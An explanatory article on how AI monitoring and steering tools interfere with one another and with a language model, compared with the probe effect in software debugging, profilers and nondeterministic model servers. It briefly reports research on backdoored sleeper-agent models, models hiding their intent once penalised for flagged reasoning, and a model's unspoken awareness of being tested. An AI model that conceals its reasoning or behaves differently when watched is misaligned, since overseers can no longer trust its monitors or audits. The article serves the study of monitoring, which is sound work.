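# When monitoring tools for AI systems interfere with each other or with the model

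## What the monitoring tools read and what they change

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on examples instead of writing rules for its behaviour, so they have to watch what it does, and sometimes what happens inside it, to learn whether it works as intended. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) uses "monitorability" to mean how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether that is what they intended.

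*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) sorts monitoring methods by where their evidence comes from. Black-box monitoring uses a model's outputs and written reasoning, and white-box monitoring inspects its internal activity. Developers also have tools that alter the internal activity to change how the model behaves or to test an idea about how it works. All of these tools can run on the same model at once, and whether they interfere with one another depends on which part of the computation each one reads or changes.

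### How a transformer computes a token

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token and its position. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that position. The model then runs through a stack of layers (Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, has 34), and each layer adds two vectors to the stream. One comes from an attention block, which draws on the current position and all earlier ones. The other comes from a feed-forward block, which works on a single position. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the update in a form equivalent to this:

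hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + fₗ

Here hₗ is the residual stream after layer l, and aₗ and fₗ are the attention and feed-forward contributions. An activation is the vector the model has computed at a given layer and token position. After the last layer, the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by a matrix, which gives one number for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns those numbers into probabilities. The software uses the probabilities to pick a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

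*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that all the model's components share, a view it takes from Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). This sharing matters for interference because layers add to the stream without overwriting it. A vector inserted at layer 16 remains part of the sum at every later layer unless one of those layers adds something that cancels it. Attention also carries the change to later positions, and if the change alters a chosen token, that token becomes part of the input for everything that follows.

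The model's own parts write to the stream much as an outside tool does. A feed-forward block consists of many units called neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026) point out in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that each neuron adds one fixed vector multiplied by the strength of its response. The sum does not show which part came from the model and which from an engineer, though an inserted vector may be unusually large or point in a direction the model seldom uses.

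### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A linear probe is a small classifier that turns an activation into a score:

s = w·h + b

The weight vector w has one entry for each entry of the activation h. The dot product w·h multiplies the matching entries and adds up the results, and b is a constant. If s exceeds a threshold, the probe raises an alarm. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, describe the usual procedure, which is to collect labeled examples ("deceptive", "honest"), record the activations at one layer, and fit w and b by logistic regression, a standard method for separating two classes.

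A classifier this simple works because models seem to store many concepts as directions in the space of activations, and *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) cites a large body of evidence for this. In an early safety application, Anthropic's *probes catch sleeper agents* tested probes on models that researchers had trained to behave well until a trigger appeared and then misbehave. Probes trained on small, generic datasets, with no special knowledge of those models, distinguished safe prompts from ones that would set off the bad behaviour. Researchers build such detectors in the hope that deception is harder for a model to keep out of its activations than out of its answers. Probes also need little extra computation, because they reuse activations the model has already computed. In 2025 Anthropic reported on its Alignment Science Blog that linear probes detected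 jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to do what it would normally refuse) about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the model's size, while adding almost no computation.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns, without labels, to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The hope is that each direction stands for one concept. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) reports that the dictionaries hold 16,000 to 65,000 directions for small models and up to 16 million for large ones, and that people or a strong language model must label the directions afterwards.

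### Steering and projecting out

Steering adds a chosen vector v to the activation while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the other way. Researchers usually compute v as a difference of means. They run the model on text that shows a trait and on text that does not, average the activations in each set, and subtract the second average from the first. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) used this method to build vectors for "evil", sycophancy and the tendency to make up facts. Adding the "evil" vector made the model talk about unethical acts. When the researchers subtracted such vectors from models that had picked up bad traits in training, the traits weakened, but the models' scores on a general knowledge test could also fall.

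Projecting out removes a direction. For a vector v of length 1,

h′ = h − (v·h)v

The term v·h measures how much of h lies along v, and the formula subtracts that amount, so v·h′ is zero for any h. Steering adds the same vector at every token, while projecting out removes an amount that depends on the activation.

A two-dimensional example shows the difference, though real vectors have several thousand dimensions. Let h = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), so that v·h = 2. Steering with α = 3 gives h′ = (3.8, 3.4), which raises the component along v from 2 to 5. Projecting out v instead gives h′ = (0.8, −0.6), which reduces the component to 0.

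A direction used to measure something in a model's activations can also be used to change them. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) notes that researchers have used directions from probes for both purposes, and Bhalla and colleagues do the same when they replace v with a probe's weights. But a probe may pick up a feature that merely accompanies the behaviour in its training examples, and pushing on that feature need not produce the behaviour. Bhalla and colleagues tested interventions on four models of up to 8 billion parameters, using 210 open-ended prompts. The interventions' success varied by feature and model, and they often made the text less coherent. Asking for the change in the prompt worked better.

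### Monitors that read behaviour

A behavioural monitor evaluates what the model writes or does, without using its activations. The simplest kind is an output classifier, a model trained on labelled examples to score text for one type of content, such as instructions for making a weapon. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a defence against jailbreaks in which classifiers evaluate a response together with the conversation that led to it.

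A model judge is a general language model with written instructions about what to look for. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes how OpenAI used one, GPT-5.4 Thinking, to review its coding agents' sessions after they had ended. The model checked the agents' reasoning and tool use and passed suspicious cases to people.

Such judges overlap with chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning many models write before they answer. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) showed that a language model reading this text could catch other models exploiting loopholes. The method only works while models write down the thoughts that matter. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) studied two rough indicators of whether they will: how well a model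 reasons without writing, and how far it can control its written reasoning. Base models that predict text better also reason better without writing, and reinforcement learning (training by reward) can increase a model's control over what it writes. The OpenAI researchers concluded that written reasoning will become harder to monitor as models grow more intelligent. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and gives this as a reason to quickly develop tools that inspect activations.

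### Error rates and the operating point

Most of these monitors produce a score and flag a case when the score reaches a chosen threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of bad cases that the monitor flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but never reduce it. The pair of rates at the threshold in use is the monitor's operating point.

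Small false-positive rates matter because harmful conversations are rare. If 100 conversations in a million are harmful, a monitor with a 90% true-positive rate and a 1% false-positive rate catches 90 of the harmful ones and raises 9,999 false alarms. Even much lower rates can hurt a product. *Constitutional Classifiers++* cites an earlier defence that refused 0.38% of production traffic and required 23% more computation, which limited its practical use.

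Researchers often summarise a monitor's performance across all thresholds with the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots true-positive rate against false-positive rate. It equals the chance that the monitor scores a random bad case above a random good one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can hide interference. For example, a monitor might score four harmless cases at −3, −2, −1 and 0, and four bad ones at 1, 2, 3 and 4. With the threshold at 0.5, it makes no mistakes. If another tool adds 2 to every score, each bad case still outranks each harmless one and the AUROC is still 1, but two of the four harmless cases now set off the alarm. Tests of whether a monitor still works alongside another tool therefore need to check its performance at the chosen threshold as well as its AUROC.

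### Which tools change the computation

Steering and projecting out change the activation, so later layers compute from h′ instead of h. A probe computes a score from a copy of the activation and leaves the original unchanged, so in exact arithmetic the model assigns the same next-token probabilities with or without the probe. Output classifiers, model judges and chain-of-thought monitors also read without changing the model's computation.

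A sparse autoencoder can either read a model's activations or change them. An engineer may run it on a copy of an activation, or may replace the activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction to edit one of its directions. The reconstruction is not exact, so the replacement changes the activation even before the engineer edits a direction.

Reading a model's activations can still affect its output and timing. Computers round numbers, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. If a server has to run the model's calculations differently to expose the activations, the last digits may change, and this can change which token is chosen when two are almost equally likely. The extra work can also change how long the calculations take.

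A monitor's alarm can also trigger automatic safeguards or human review, according to the AI Security Institute. When a safeguard blocks an agent's command, the agent continues from a different situation, so the rest of the session differs from what it would have been without the monitor.

Monitoring tools change a model most when developers use their readings in training. If developers reward a model for low scores on a monitor, it may learn to avoid detection while continuing the behaviour. When OpenAI penalised "bad thoughts" in written reasoning, most of the misbehaviour continued and the models hid their intent. The monitor itself only read the reasoning, and the model changed because training used those readings.

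### Three directions of interference

Steering a model towards one behaviour can also change others. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three open models towards one behaviour at a time and had a separate language model score the results on 67 behaviours. Steering Gemma-3-4B towards taking more initiative changed 36 other behaviours. Random vectors barely changed the scores, so the effects depended on the particular steering direction and not just on disturbing the model.

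**A tool changes another tool's reading.** Anthropic proposes persona vectors both for monitoring, by measuring how strongly an activation points along the vector, and for steering. Its experiments do not test what happens to the monitor while the steering is on, but part of the answer follows from the formulas. If a probe reads the activation just after the steering, its score becomes

s′ = w·(h + αv) + b = s + α(w·v)

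In the two-number example, a probe with w = v and b = −3 gives −1 before steering and 2 after it. With a threshold of 0, the steering alone sets off the alarm. The score shifts by the same amount whether or not the model's behaviour changes, so the score alone is not enough to tell whether the new reading correctly reflects a changed model or is an artefact. When w and v are at right angles, w·v is zero and the score at that layer does not change. The score of a probe several layers later can still change, because the layers in between have processed the altered stream.

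**The model responds to being measured.** *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool trained to translate activations into sentences, which Anthropic used to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The audit found cases of evaluation awareness that the model had not put into words, in which its activations pointed to a belief that it was being tested. A model that recognises a test may not behave differently in it, but it could, so good conduct in the audit is weaker evidence of how the model will behave after release.

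Developers already run such tools side by side. In the Claude Opus 4.6 audit, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the translated activations against other interpretability techniques and against the effects of varying the prompt. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists the layers of the company's internal monitoring: activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response. None of these layers steers the model, so interference in such a system would have to come from how the servers run the probes, what the alarms trigger, or training on the results. An audit that steers a model and probes it in the same run also has to account for the shift α(w·v).

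## How measuring a running program changes it, from debuggers to model servers

Reading a model's activations can change its timing and the rounding of its arithmetic, even when the tool doesn't edit them. Programmers had this problem long before language models existed, because a debugger, logging statement or timer uses processor time and memory, which slightly changes the conditions the program runs in. Engineers use the term "probe effect" for a change in a system's behaviour caused by measuring it. The term comes from electronics, where touching a circuit with a test probe adds a little capacitance or resistance, which can make a faulty circuit work or a working one fail. "Probe" here means any measuring instrument, not just a classifier that reads activations.

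### How a delay hides or creates a fault

A thread is a sequence of instructions that runs alongside others in the same program. Suppose two threads share a counter that starts at 0. Each thread reads the counter, adds 1 and writes the result back 2 microseconds after reading. The program has a fault, because nothing stops one thread from reading the counter before the other has written its update. Programmers call this a race, since the final count depends on the threads' timing.

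Whether anyone notices the fault depends on timing. The table gives all times in microseconds. The first thread always reads at time 0, and the added log line takes 4 microseconds.

| Log line | First thread writes | Second thread reads | Second thread writes | Final count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 at time 2 | 1 at time 3 | 2 at time 5 | 2 (correct) |
| In the first thread, after its read | 1 at time 6 | 0 at time 3 | 1 at time 5 | 1 (wrong) |
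| None | 1 at time 2 | 0 at time 1 | 1 at time 3 | 1 (wrong) |
| In the second thread, before its read | 1 at time 2 | 1 at time 5 | 2 at time 7 | 2 (correct) |

In the first two rows, the log line changes the program's answer from right to wrong. In the last two, a programmer adds a log line to find out why the count is wrong, and the count comes out right. The fault is still there, and the program will lose updates again when the programmer removes the line.

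Two threads of three steps each (read, add, write) can interleave in 20 different orders. Only two give the right count, the ones in which one thread finishes before the other starts. The program may still run correctly for months if its usual timing produces one of those two orders.

Jason Gait studied the problem experimentally in *A Probe Effect in Concurrent Programs* (1986). He added delays to a concurrent program that had synchronisation errors and found that the delays could mask the errors. Most debugging tools also add delays, so they may hide the errors a programmer is using them to find.

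By then programmers already had a joking name, "Heisenbug", for a fault that disappears or changes when someone tries to observe it. The word appears in the proceedings of a 1983 symposium on debugging, attributed to a participant. Jim Gray of the computer maker Tandem used it in a 1985 report on why computers stop, and people sometimes wrongly credit him with inventing it. Gray contrasted Heisenbugs with "Bohrbugs", which fail the same way every time. The difference mattered to him because a system can often recover from a Heisenbug by retrying the failed operation. The name is a pun on Werner Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, though the physical idea that fits is the observer effect, a separate concept.

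### Controlling the order of events

The simplest remedy is to measure how long the instrument takes and subtract it. In the example, an engineer who knows that the log line takes 4 microseconds can correct every recorded time. But this does not correct the final count, because the log line changed the order in which the threads read and wrote.

Other remedies control the order directly. Ben-Asher, Eytani and colleagues describe "noise makers", tools that force extra thread switches while a program runs so that hidden bugs are more likely to appear. Their model sorts locations in a program into good, neutral and bad ones by how a switch there affects the chance of seeing the bug, so a switch in a bad location can make the bug harder to find.

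CHESS, a testing tool that Microsoft researchers described in 2008, searches thread orders systematically instead of leaving them to chance. It controls which thread runs next, repeats a test with a different order each time, and can reproduce an order that caused a failure. Two threads of 10 steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and two threads of 20 steps each in about 138 billion, so CHESS concentrates on orders with only a few forced interruptions. This is enough to expose the fault in the counter example, which takes a single interruption between the first thread's read and its write, but it can miss a bug that needs many interruptions. The test's inputs must also stay the same from run to run.

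Record and replay lets a programmer study a run that has already happened. A recorder logs whatever could vary, such as the inputs and the order in which threads used shared data, and a replayer then forces the program through the same sequence. The programmer can add slow instruments during the replay without changing the order of events. The same approach could work for comparing monitors on a fixed piece of model text. However, the recorder has to be running when the failure occurs, and its own delays can prevent the failure from happening.

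### Counters that disturb other counters

Measurement can also change a program with a single thread. This can happen even with the processor's hardware counters, which track events such as clock cycles and cache misses (cases where data was not in the processor's fast memory). The hardware does the counting, and the software only has to set up the counters and read them.

In *Observer Effect and Measurement Bias in Performance Analysis*, Mytkowicz, Sweeney and colleagues (2008) tested whether using performance counters changes how a program runs. They ran nine standard benchmark programs on a Pentium 4 processor, starting with one counter and adding more. They put the measuring code in a wrapper that ran before and after each benchmark, so the benchmark's own code stayed the same, but the number of clock cycles still changed. For a video encoder called h264ref, the highest and lowest results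 differed by 20% of the baseline. Adding counters did not always slow a program, and another benchmark, libquantum, ran 7% faster with two counters than with one.

The counters also changed each other's readings. One counted the cycles the processor spent stalled while running perlbench, a Perl interpreter. As the researchers switched on other counters, its reading ranged from 0.94 to 1.04 times the value it gave alone. An engineer who saw the higher reading might look for the cause of stalls that the measurement had added.

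Software counters, which run an extra instruction each time an event occurs, had a larger effect. In perlbench they increased the number of executed instructions by less than 2%, yet the program ran from 15% faster to 8% slower. Because the effect went in both directions and did not grow steadily with the number of counters, Mytkowicz and colleagues concluded that it could not simply be subtracted from the measurements.

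They then traced the hardware result to environment variables, short pieces of text that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. The wrapper read the list of events to count from these variables, and a longer list took up more memory and moved the program's data to different addresses. When the researchers padded the text to a constant length, h264ref's cycle count barely changed however many counters they used. The counting itself therefore had little effect, and the earlier change came from how they requested it. Someone could make the same mistake with a language model by blaming a probe for a change caused by the server configuration needed to run it.

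When a linear probe reads the same layer where a steering vector is added, an engineer can correct the probe's score by subtracting the shift α(w·v), where α is the steering strength, w is the probe's weight vector and v is the steering vector. This correction fails for probes at later layers.

### Bias from the experimental set-up

Things other than instruments can also move a program's data around. In *Producing Wrong Data Without Doing Anything Obviously Wrong!*, Mytkowicz, Diwan and colleagues (2009) tested whether a stronger optimisation setting makes programs faster, a question compiler researchers often ask. A compiler translates source code into machine instructions, and the researchers compared two of its settings, O2 and the more aggressive O3. They used 12 benchmark programs and changed two details that should not have mattered, the size of an unused environment variable and the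 link order (the order in which the build tools join the compiled pieces of a program).

With 33 link orders and five runs of each version, the measured effect of O3 on perlbench ranged from a 7% slowdown to an 8% speedup. For five of the 12 benchmarks, link order alone determined whether O3 appeared to speed the program up or slow it down. Changing the size of the unused variable moved the result for lbm, a fluid simulation, from a 12% slowdown to a 9% speedup. Repeating the runs did not help, because each set-up gave nearly the same wrong answer every time. The small error bars covered only random variation within one set-up.

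Mytkowicz and colleagues call this measurement bias, meaning that the test conditions favour one of the two things being compared. It differs from the probe effect, where collecting data changes the system. They reviewed 88 recent papers that had a section on experimental method and found none that dealt with measurement bias adequately. Those papers reported a median improvement of 10%, which a bias of this size could easily obscure.

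One remedy is to randomise the set-up. The researchers combined 22 link orders with 22 environment sizes, which gave 484 set-ups, and ran perlbench three times in each under both compiler settings. Across all of them, O3 made the program 0.7% faster, plus or minus 0.3 percentage points. Randomising turns a hidden bias into random variation that can be handled statistically, but only for the details the experimenter varied. It also does nothing about the probe effect, according to the 2008 report, because the same instrument is present in every set-up.

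Another remedy is to change the suspected cause and see whether the effect goes away. When the researchers held constant the starting address of the stack, an area of memory for temporary data, environment size no longer affected any benchmark except perlbench. That program copies its environment into a second area of memory, and holding that area's position constant too removed most of the remaining effect. Such tests can show that an explanation is false, but they take a lot of work, and someone has to think of the right cause to test first.

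### Profilers that disagree

Research on profilers gives reasons for caution about assuming that instruments are right when they agree, as engineers often hope when they use several. A sampling profiler pauses a program at intervals and records which method, or named block of code, is running. The method recorded most often is supposedly the one that takes the most time.

In 2010 Mytkowicz and three co-authors compared four Java profilers (xprof, hprof, JProfiler and YourKit). The profilers often disagreed about which methods took the most time, so at least some of them were wrong. The researchers had no correct profile to compare against, so they inserted an extra calculation with a predictable effect into a method and checked whether the profiler added the right amount of time to that method. Burchell and Marr point out in *Divining Profiler Accuracy* (2025) that the inserted calculation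 can change how Java optimises the program as it runs, so the test can itself cause a probe effect.

The 2010 study, quoted in Pendleton (2010), found one main cause. All four profilers could take a sample only at a "yield point", a place where Java can safely pause the program. To save time, the compiler leaves yield points out of some loops. If a profiler tries to sample during such a loop, it has to wait for the loop to finish, and may then attribute the time to a different method. The profilers also affected where the compiler put yield points. As Manson (2010) explains, the compiler's decisions depend on everything in the system, including the profiler, so each profiler was sampling a slightly different version of the program.

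The researchers built a prototype that sampled at random moments, and it correctly identified the important methods in their case studies. Klijn (2014) later reported in *How accurately do Java profilers predict runtime performance bottlenecks?* that sampling profilers still disagreed with one another more often than they agreed. By 2023 some profilers had features to avoid the yield-point problem. In *Don’t Trust Your Profiler*, Burchell, Larose and colleagues (2023) tested six profilers on 14 small programs, with 30 runs of each. The profilers slowed the programs by only 1% to 5.4% on average, and each usually identified the same top method from run to run. Different profilers still identified different top methods, so low overhead and repeatable results were not enough to make a profile correct.

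In a 2025 study, Burchell and Marr slowed down chosen pieces of machine code after Java had optimised them, so that the test did not disturb the optimisation. Three of the four current profilers they tested attributed most of the added time to the right place, but JProfiler misplaced most of it.

The four profilers in the 2010 study all sampled at yield points, so they all had difficulty measuring a loop without any, and their agreement about that loop would have meant little. Several monitors running on a language model might miss the same cases for a similar reason if they share training data or read the same layer.

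### Instruments that cannot run together

Sometimes two instruments cannot run together because they need the same resource. The Clang compiler, for example, has tools called sanitizers that add checks to a program when it is built. AddressSanitizer detects memory errors, such as reading past the end of a list, and ThreadSanitizer detects data races. Each keeps a "shadow" record of the program's memory in its own format, and both replace some of the same system functions, so Clang does not allow them in the same build. Developers make two versions and test each separately, which means neither tool checks the run that the other one checked.

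Debuggers on Linux have a similar limit because they usually control a program through ptrace, a system facility that allows only one tracer per thread at a time. If a debugger is already attached, a second tool that needs ptrace gets an error. Processors also have a limited number of hardware counters. The Pentium 4 in the 2008 experiments could collect up to 18 kinds of event at once, while a Core Duo could collect only two.

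These conflicts are easy to notice because the compiler or operating system reports an error. The stalled-cycle counter was more dangerous because it kept giving plausible numbers while other counters were changing them. Interference between tools on a language model will often be hard to notice too, because a probe on a steered model still returns a score, with no warning from the software.

### How other users' requests change a model's answer

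A model server runs a language model for many users at once and processes their requests in batches to use its hardware efficiently. In practice, the same prompt can produce different answers even when the temperature, which controls the randomness of token choice, is 0 and the software always takes the token with the highest score. Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab investigated the reason in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, which Zhang (2025) summarises in *Notes & Learnings*.

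Computers do most calculations with fractions using floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. The computer rounds after each step, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the result.

This can change a word, as a small decimal example shows. Suppose the computer keeps three significant digits and is choosing between tokens A and B. B's score is 10.1. A's score is the sum of eight numbers, 10.0 followed by seven copies of 0.04.

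- If the computer adds them from left to right, 10.0 + 0.04 is 10.04, which rounds back to 10.0. The same happens at each later step, so the total is 10.0 and the model picks B.
- If the computer splits the numbers into two blocks of four, the first block still comes to 10.0. The second contains only small numbers and comes to 0.16. Adding the two gives 10.16, which rounds to 10.2, and the model picks A.

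The exact sum is 10.28, which neither method gives. Real models keep more digits, but they also add thousands of numbers at a time. Precision strongly affects how close two scores must be for this to happen. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, compared with about 0.000002 in the usual 32-bit format.

Batch size can change how the server splits the sums. With a large batch, a kernel (a program that does arithmetic on a graphics chip) can keep the whole chip busy by giving each processing unit complete sums. With a small batch, there may be too few sums to occupy every unit, so the kernel cuts each sum into blocks and combines the partial results. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), the largest source of the variation is that other people's requests change the batch size,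 which changes the order and size of the blocks.

Given exactly the same batch, the server would produce the same numbers again. Results seem to vary at random because the user cannot see or control who else is using the server. Many engineers had instead blamed the graphics chip, which runs many calculations in parallel. Results can vary at random if the order of addition depends on which calculation finishes first, but according to the Thinking Machines post that Willison quotes, a normal run of a language model usually contains no operation of this kind. The unused environment variable in the compiler experiments similarly lay outside the program and changed the result through a route nobody was monitoring.

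Researchers sent the same prompt, asking about the physicist Richard Feynman, 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026) also reports this figure. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight gave it as New York City. Once answers differ, they can diverge further even if no later rounding error affects them.

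Long answers are more likely to split. If each token had a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing, and the chances were independent, the probability of at least one change would be about 10% over 100 tokens and 63% over 1,000. Reasoning models are therefore more exposed, because they write at length before they answer. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Yuan and colleagues ran a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model in bfloat16, always taking the highest-scoring token, and changed only the type of graphics chip, the number of chips and the batch size. The model's accuracy varied by up to 9%, and the length of its answers by up to 9,000 tokens.

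There are two main remedies, and both reduce speed or use more memory. One is to use batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these, all 1,000 answers in the Feynman test were identical. LMSYS built the method into SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, and Morph puts the overhead of full determinism at about 34%. The other is to use higher precision. Yuan and colleagues proposed storing the model's weights in 16 bits to save memory but doing the calculations in 32 bits. This makes changed tokens much rarer, although the order of addition can still vary.

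### Whether reading activations can change the text

A probe that only reads activations could affect a model's answer in the same way. This is an inference from how servers work. The experiments above varied batches and hardware but did not switch a probe on and off.

A probe could change a model's calculations by changing which kernels the server uses. Servers often combine several steps of a calculation into one kernel so that the intermediate results can stay in the chip's fast memory. If a probe needs one of those results, the engineer may have to use separate kernels instead. The separate kernels may add numbers in a different order, or round a result to 16 bits when saving it, where the combined kernel would have kept 32. A probe that copies a value the server was already saving avoids this problem.

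Storing activations may also change a model's output by using up memory. In a model with 34 layers and activations of 2,560 numbers, storing every activation in 16 bits takes about 174 kilobytes per token, or 17 gigabytes for 100,000 tokens. With less memory free, a server may process fewer requests at once, and the smaller batches may change the rounding. A probe that reads one layer and keeps only its score needs hardly any extra memory, but its calculations take a little time. This delay can affect which requests are batched together, much as a log line affects which thread reads a counter first.

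None of these changes should favour good or bad behaviour in general, but they could still mislead an audit. If an auditor runs a prompt once with a probe and once without, and the model misbehaves in only one of the runs, the difference may come from the batch rather than the probe. Comparing two runs without the probe, at different batch sizes, would show how much the answers vary anyway. Repeating each run in one fixed configuration would not be enough, because the same rounding may recur every time, as the same memory layout did in the compiler experiments.

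Rounding can also change a probe's score slightly, but this matters only when the score is already very close to the alarm threshold. A changed token early in an answer can cause the model to generate different text from then on, which changes the input to every monitor.

### Where the comparison with software breaks down

A debugger changes an ordinary program through physical side effects such as delays and moved data. The program has no representation of the debugger, and its instructions are the same whether or not one is attached. A program responds to the debugger itself only if a programmer has written code for that. For example, some malicious software tries to trace itself with ptrace. Since Linux allows only one tracer per process, a failed attempt suggests that a debugger is already attached, and the software can then hide its behavior.

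A language model may be able to do something similar without being programmed to. The unspoken evaluation awareness in the Claude Opus 4.6 audit is one sign of this, and researchers have also studied whether models can detect interventions on their activations. The remedies from software engineering do not address this. Batch-invariant kernels can keep a probe from changing the arithmetic, and a replay can hold the text fixed, but if the prompt looks like a test, the model can recognise that even when no probe is running.

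## How steering one behaviour changes others

Unlike debuggers and model servers, which change a program by accident, steering changes a model on purpose, but it can also change behaviours the developer didn't mean to change. A developer who adds a vector to make a model more cautious may also make it wordier or more inclined to flatter the user. A behavioural monitor may then correctly detect the wordiness and flattery in the steered model, but an auditor could still mistake them for traits of the original model.

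### Side effects as slopes

Earlier studies usually steered a model and then checked a few chosen behaviours. Ong and colleagues instead built a table, which they call a cross-effect matrix, with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each of 67 measured ones. The behaviours cover everyday assistance, coding, research, tutoring, customer support, creative writing and safety, and include empathy and refusing borderline requests.

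Each entry in the matrix is a slope. The researchers steered a model at five strengths, from pushing against a behaviour to pushing towards it, and at each strength the model answered 96 prompts four times. The prompts included vague requests ("Book me a flight"), coding problems and borderline harmful questions, because a behaviour such as refusal can only change where it has a chance to appear. A larger model, Gemma-4-31B, scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4. For each prompt, the researchers then fitted a straight line to the scores for each behaviour. Its slope is

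β = Σ(α − ᾱ)s / Σ(α − ᾱ)²

where α is the steering strength, ᾱ is the average strength and s is the score. The matrix entry is the average slope over the 96 prompts.

Suppose the steering strengths are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the empathy scores are 2.0, 2.1, 2.2, 2.3 and 2.4. The slope is 0.1 per unit of strength. Some behaviours tolerate stronger steering than others before the text breaks down, so the researchers multiplied each slope by the width of the usable range. Here the width is 4, so the reported effect is 0.4. This is the difference between the two extremes, so a developer who steers from zero in one direction should expect about half that effect.

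The team did this for three open models, with about 128,000 answers from each. They counted a behaviour as steered only if its own score moved in the intended direction. They also corrected for making thousands of comparisons, so that at most about 5% of the reported effects should be false alarms.

| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviours that steering could change | 52 | 52 | 47 |
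| Tested pairs with a significant side effect | 33% | 49% | 50% |
| Median size of a significant side effect | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Pairs with opposite effects in the two directions | 39 | 95 | 53 |
| Variation explained by plain cosine similarity | 6% | 1% | 19% |
| Variation explained by the best similarity measure | 22% | 23% | 19% |

Steering one behaviour changed 22 to 33 others on average, but the number varied widely. Steering Gemma-3-4B to detect harmful intent, for example, changed only nine. The largest side effect on that model came from steering it to explain its policies clearly, which raised its score for initiative by 1.09 points.

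Random vectors changed the scores by only about 0.007, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. That control was small, and a random vector is an easier baseline to beat than an unrelated control vector built from a real contrast. But other checks also suggest that the side effects are real. When the researchers rebuilt the matrix from two separate halves of the prompts, the effects ranked similarly in both versions, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.86.

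The scoring is the weaker part of the study. A second judge from a different model family agreed closely with the first. But when one of the researchers rated answers for 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, the agreement met the team's own standard for only four. The matrix is therefore better evidence of the many changes a language model can detect after steering than of how much a person would notice.

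### Longer answers and shorter ones

Most of the side effects follow one pattern. At one end, the model volunteers suggestions, gives examples and builds up explanations, and at the other it gives brief, punchy answers. Each steered behaviour has a number for how strongly it drives the pattern, and each measured behaviour has a number for how strongly it responds. The product of these two numbers accounts for about 64% of the variation in each model's matrix.

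The judge might have produced this pattern by scoring long answers higher on everything. Ong and colleagues tested for this. In unsteered answers, the strongest single pattern in the scores explained only 9% to 10% of their variation, so the scores for the 67 behaviours do not all measure the same thing. Answer length alone explained at most 19% of the side effects.

About half of the significant side effects stay largely the same when the researchers remove the main pattern. On the two Gemma models, these include many of the side effects on safety, but on Qwen2.5-7B the main pattern accounts for much of the effect on safety. A developer who corrects for wordiness would therefore remove many side effects but could miss the most important ones, and would have to check each model to find out which those are.

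### Why cosine similarity is a poor safety check

Researchers can check a new steering vector by comparing it with vectors for behaviours that should stay the same. They usually use cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors scaled to length 1. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The check assumes that if a vector for a friendlier tone is nearly at right angles to the vector for refusal, adding it should not change refusal.

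The side effects between two behaviours depend on which one is steered. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with a significant effect in both directions, 18% to 26% had opposite signs like this. Cosine similarity, like any symmetric measure, cannot predict both signs correctly for such a pair because it has the same value in both directions.

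For example, suppose the steering vectors for behaviours A and B are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), which have a cosine similarity of 0.6. Suppose also that later layers determine the change in behaviour A by taking the dot product of the activation change with (1, −1), and the change in B by using (0.5, 0.5) instead. Each vector then increases its own behaviour, A's by 1 and B's by 0.7. Steering towards A also increases B by 0.5, but steering towards B reduces A by 0.2. Cosine similarity doesn't capture this difference because it compares only the steering vectors, which are not the same as the directions that later layers respond to.

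Ong and colleagues tried several corrected versions of the measure, and the best explained 23% of the variation in side effects. The best version differed between models, and a developer would have to measure the side effects to know which to use. The refusal check did no better, as similarity to the refusal vector had a slightly negative correlation with the measured effect on refusal in all three models. The margins of error include zero but rule out a positive correlation above about 0.2, so low similarity is little evidence that steering will leave refusal unchanged.

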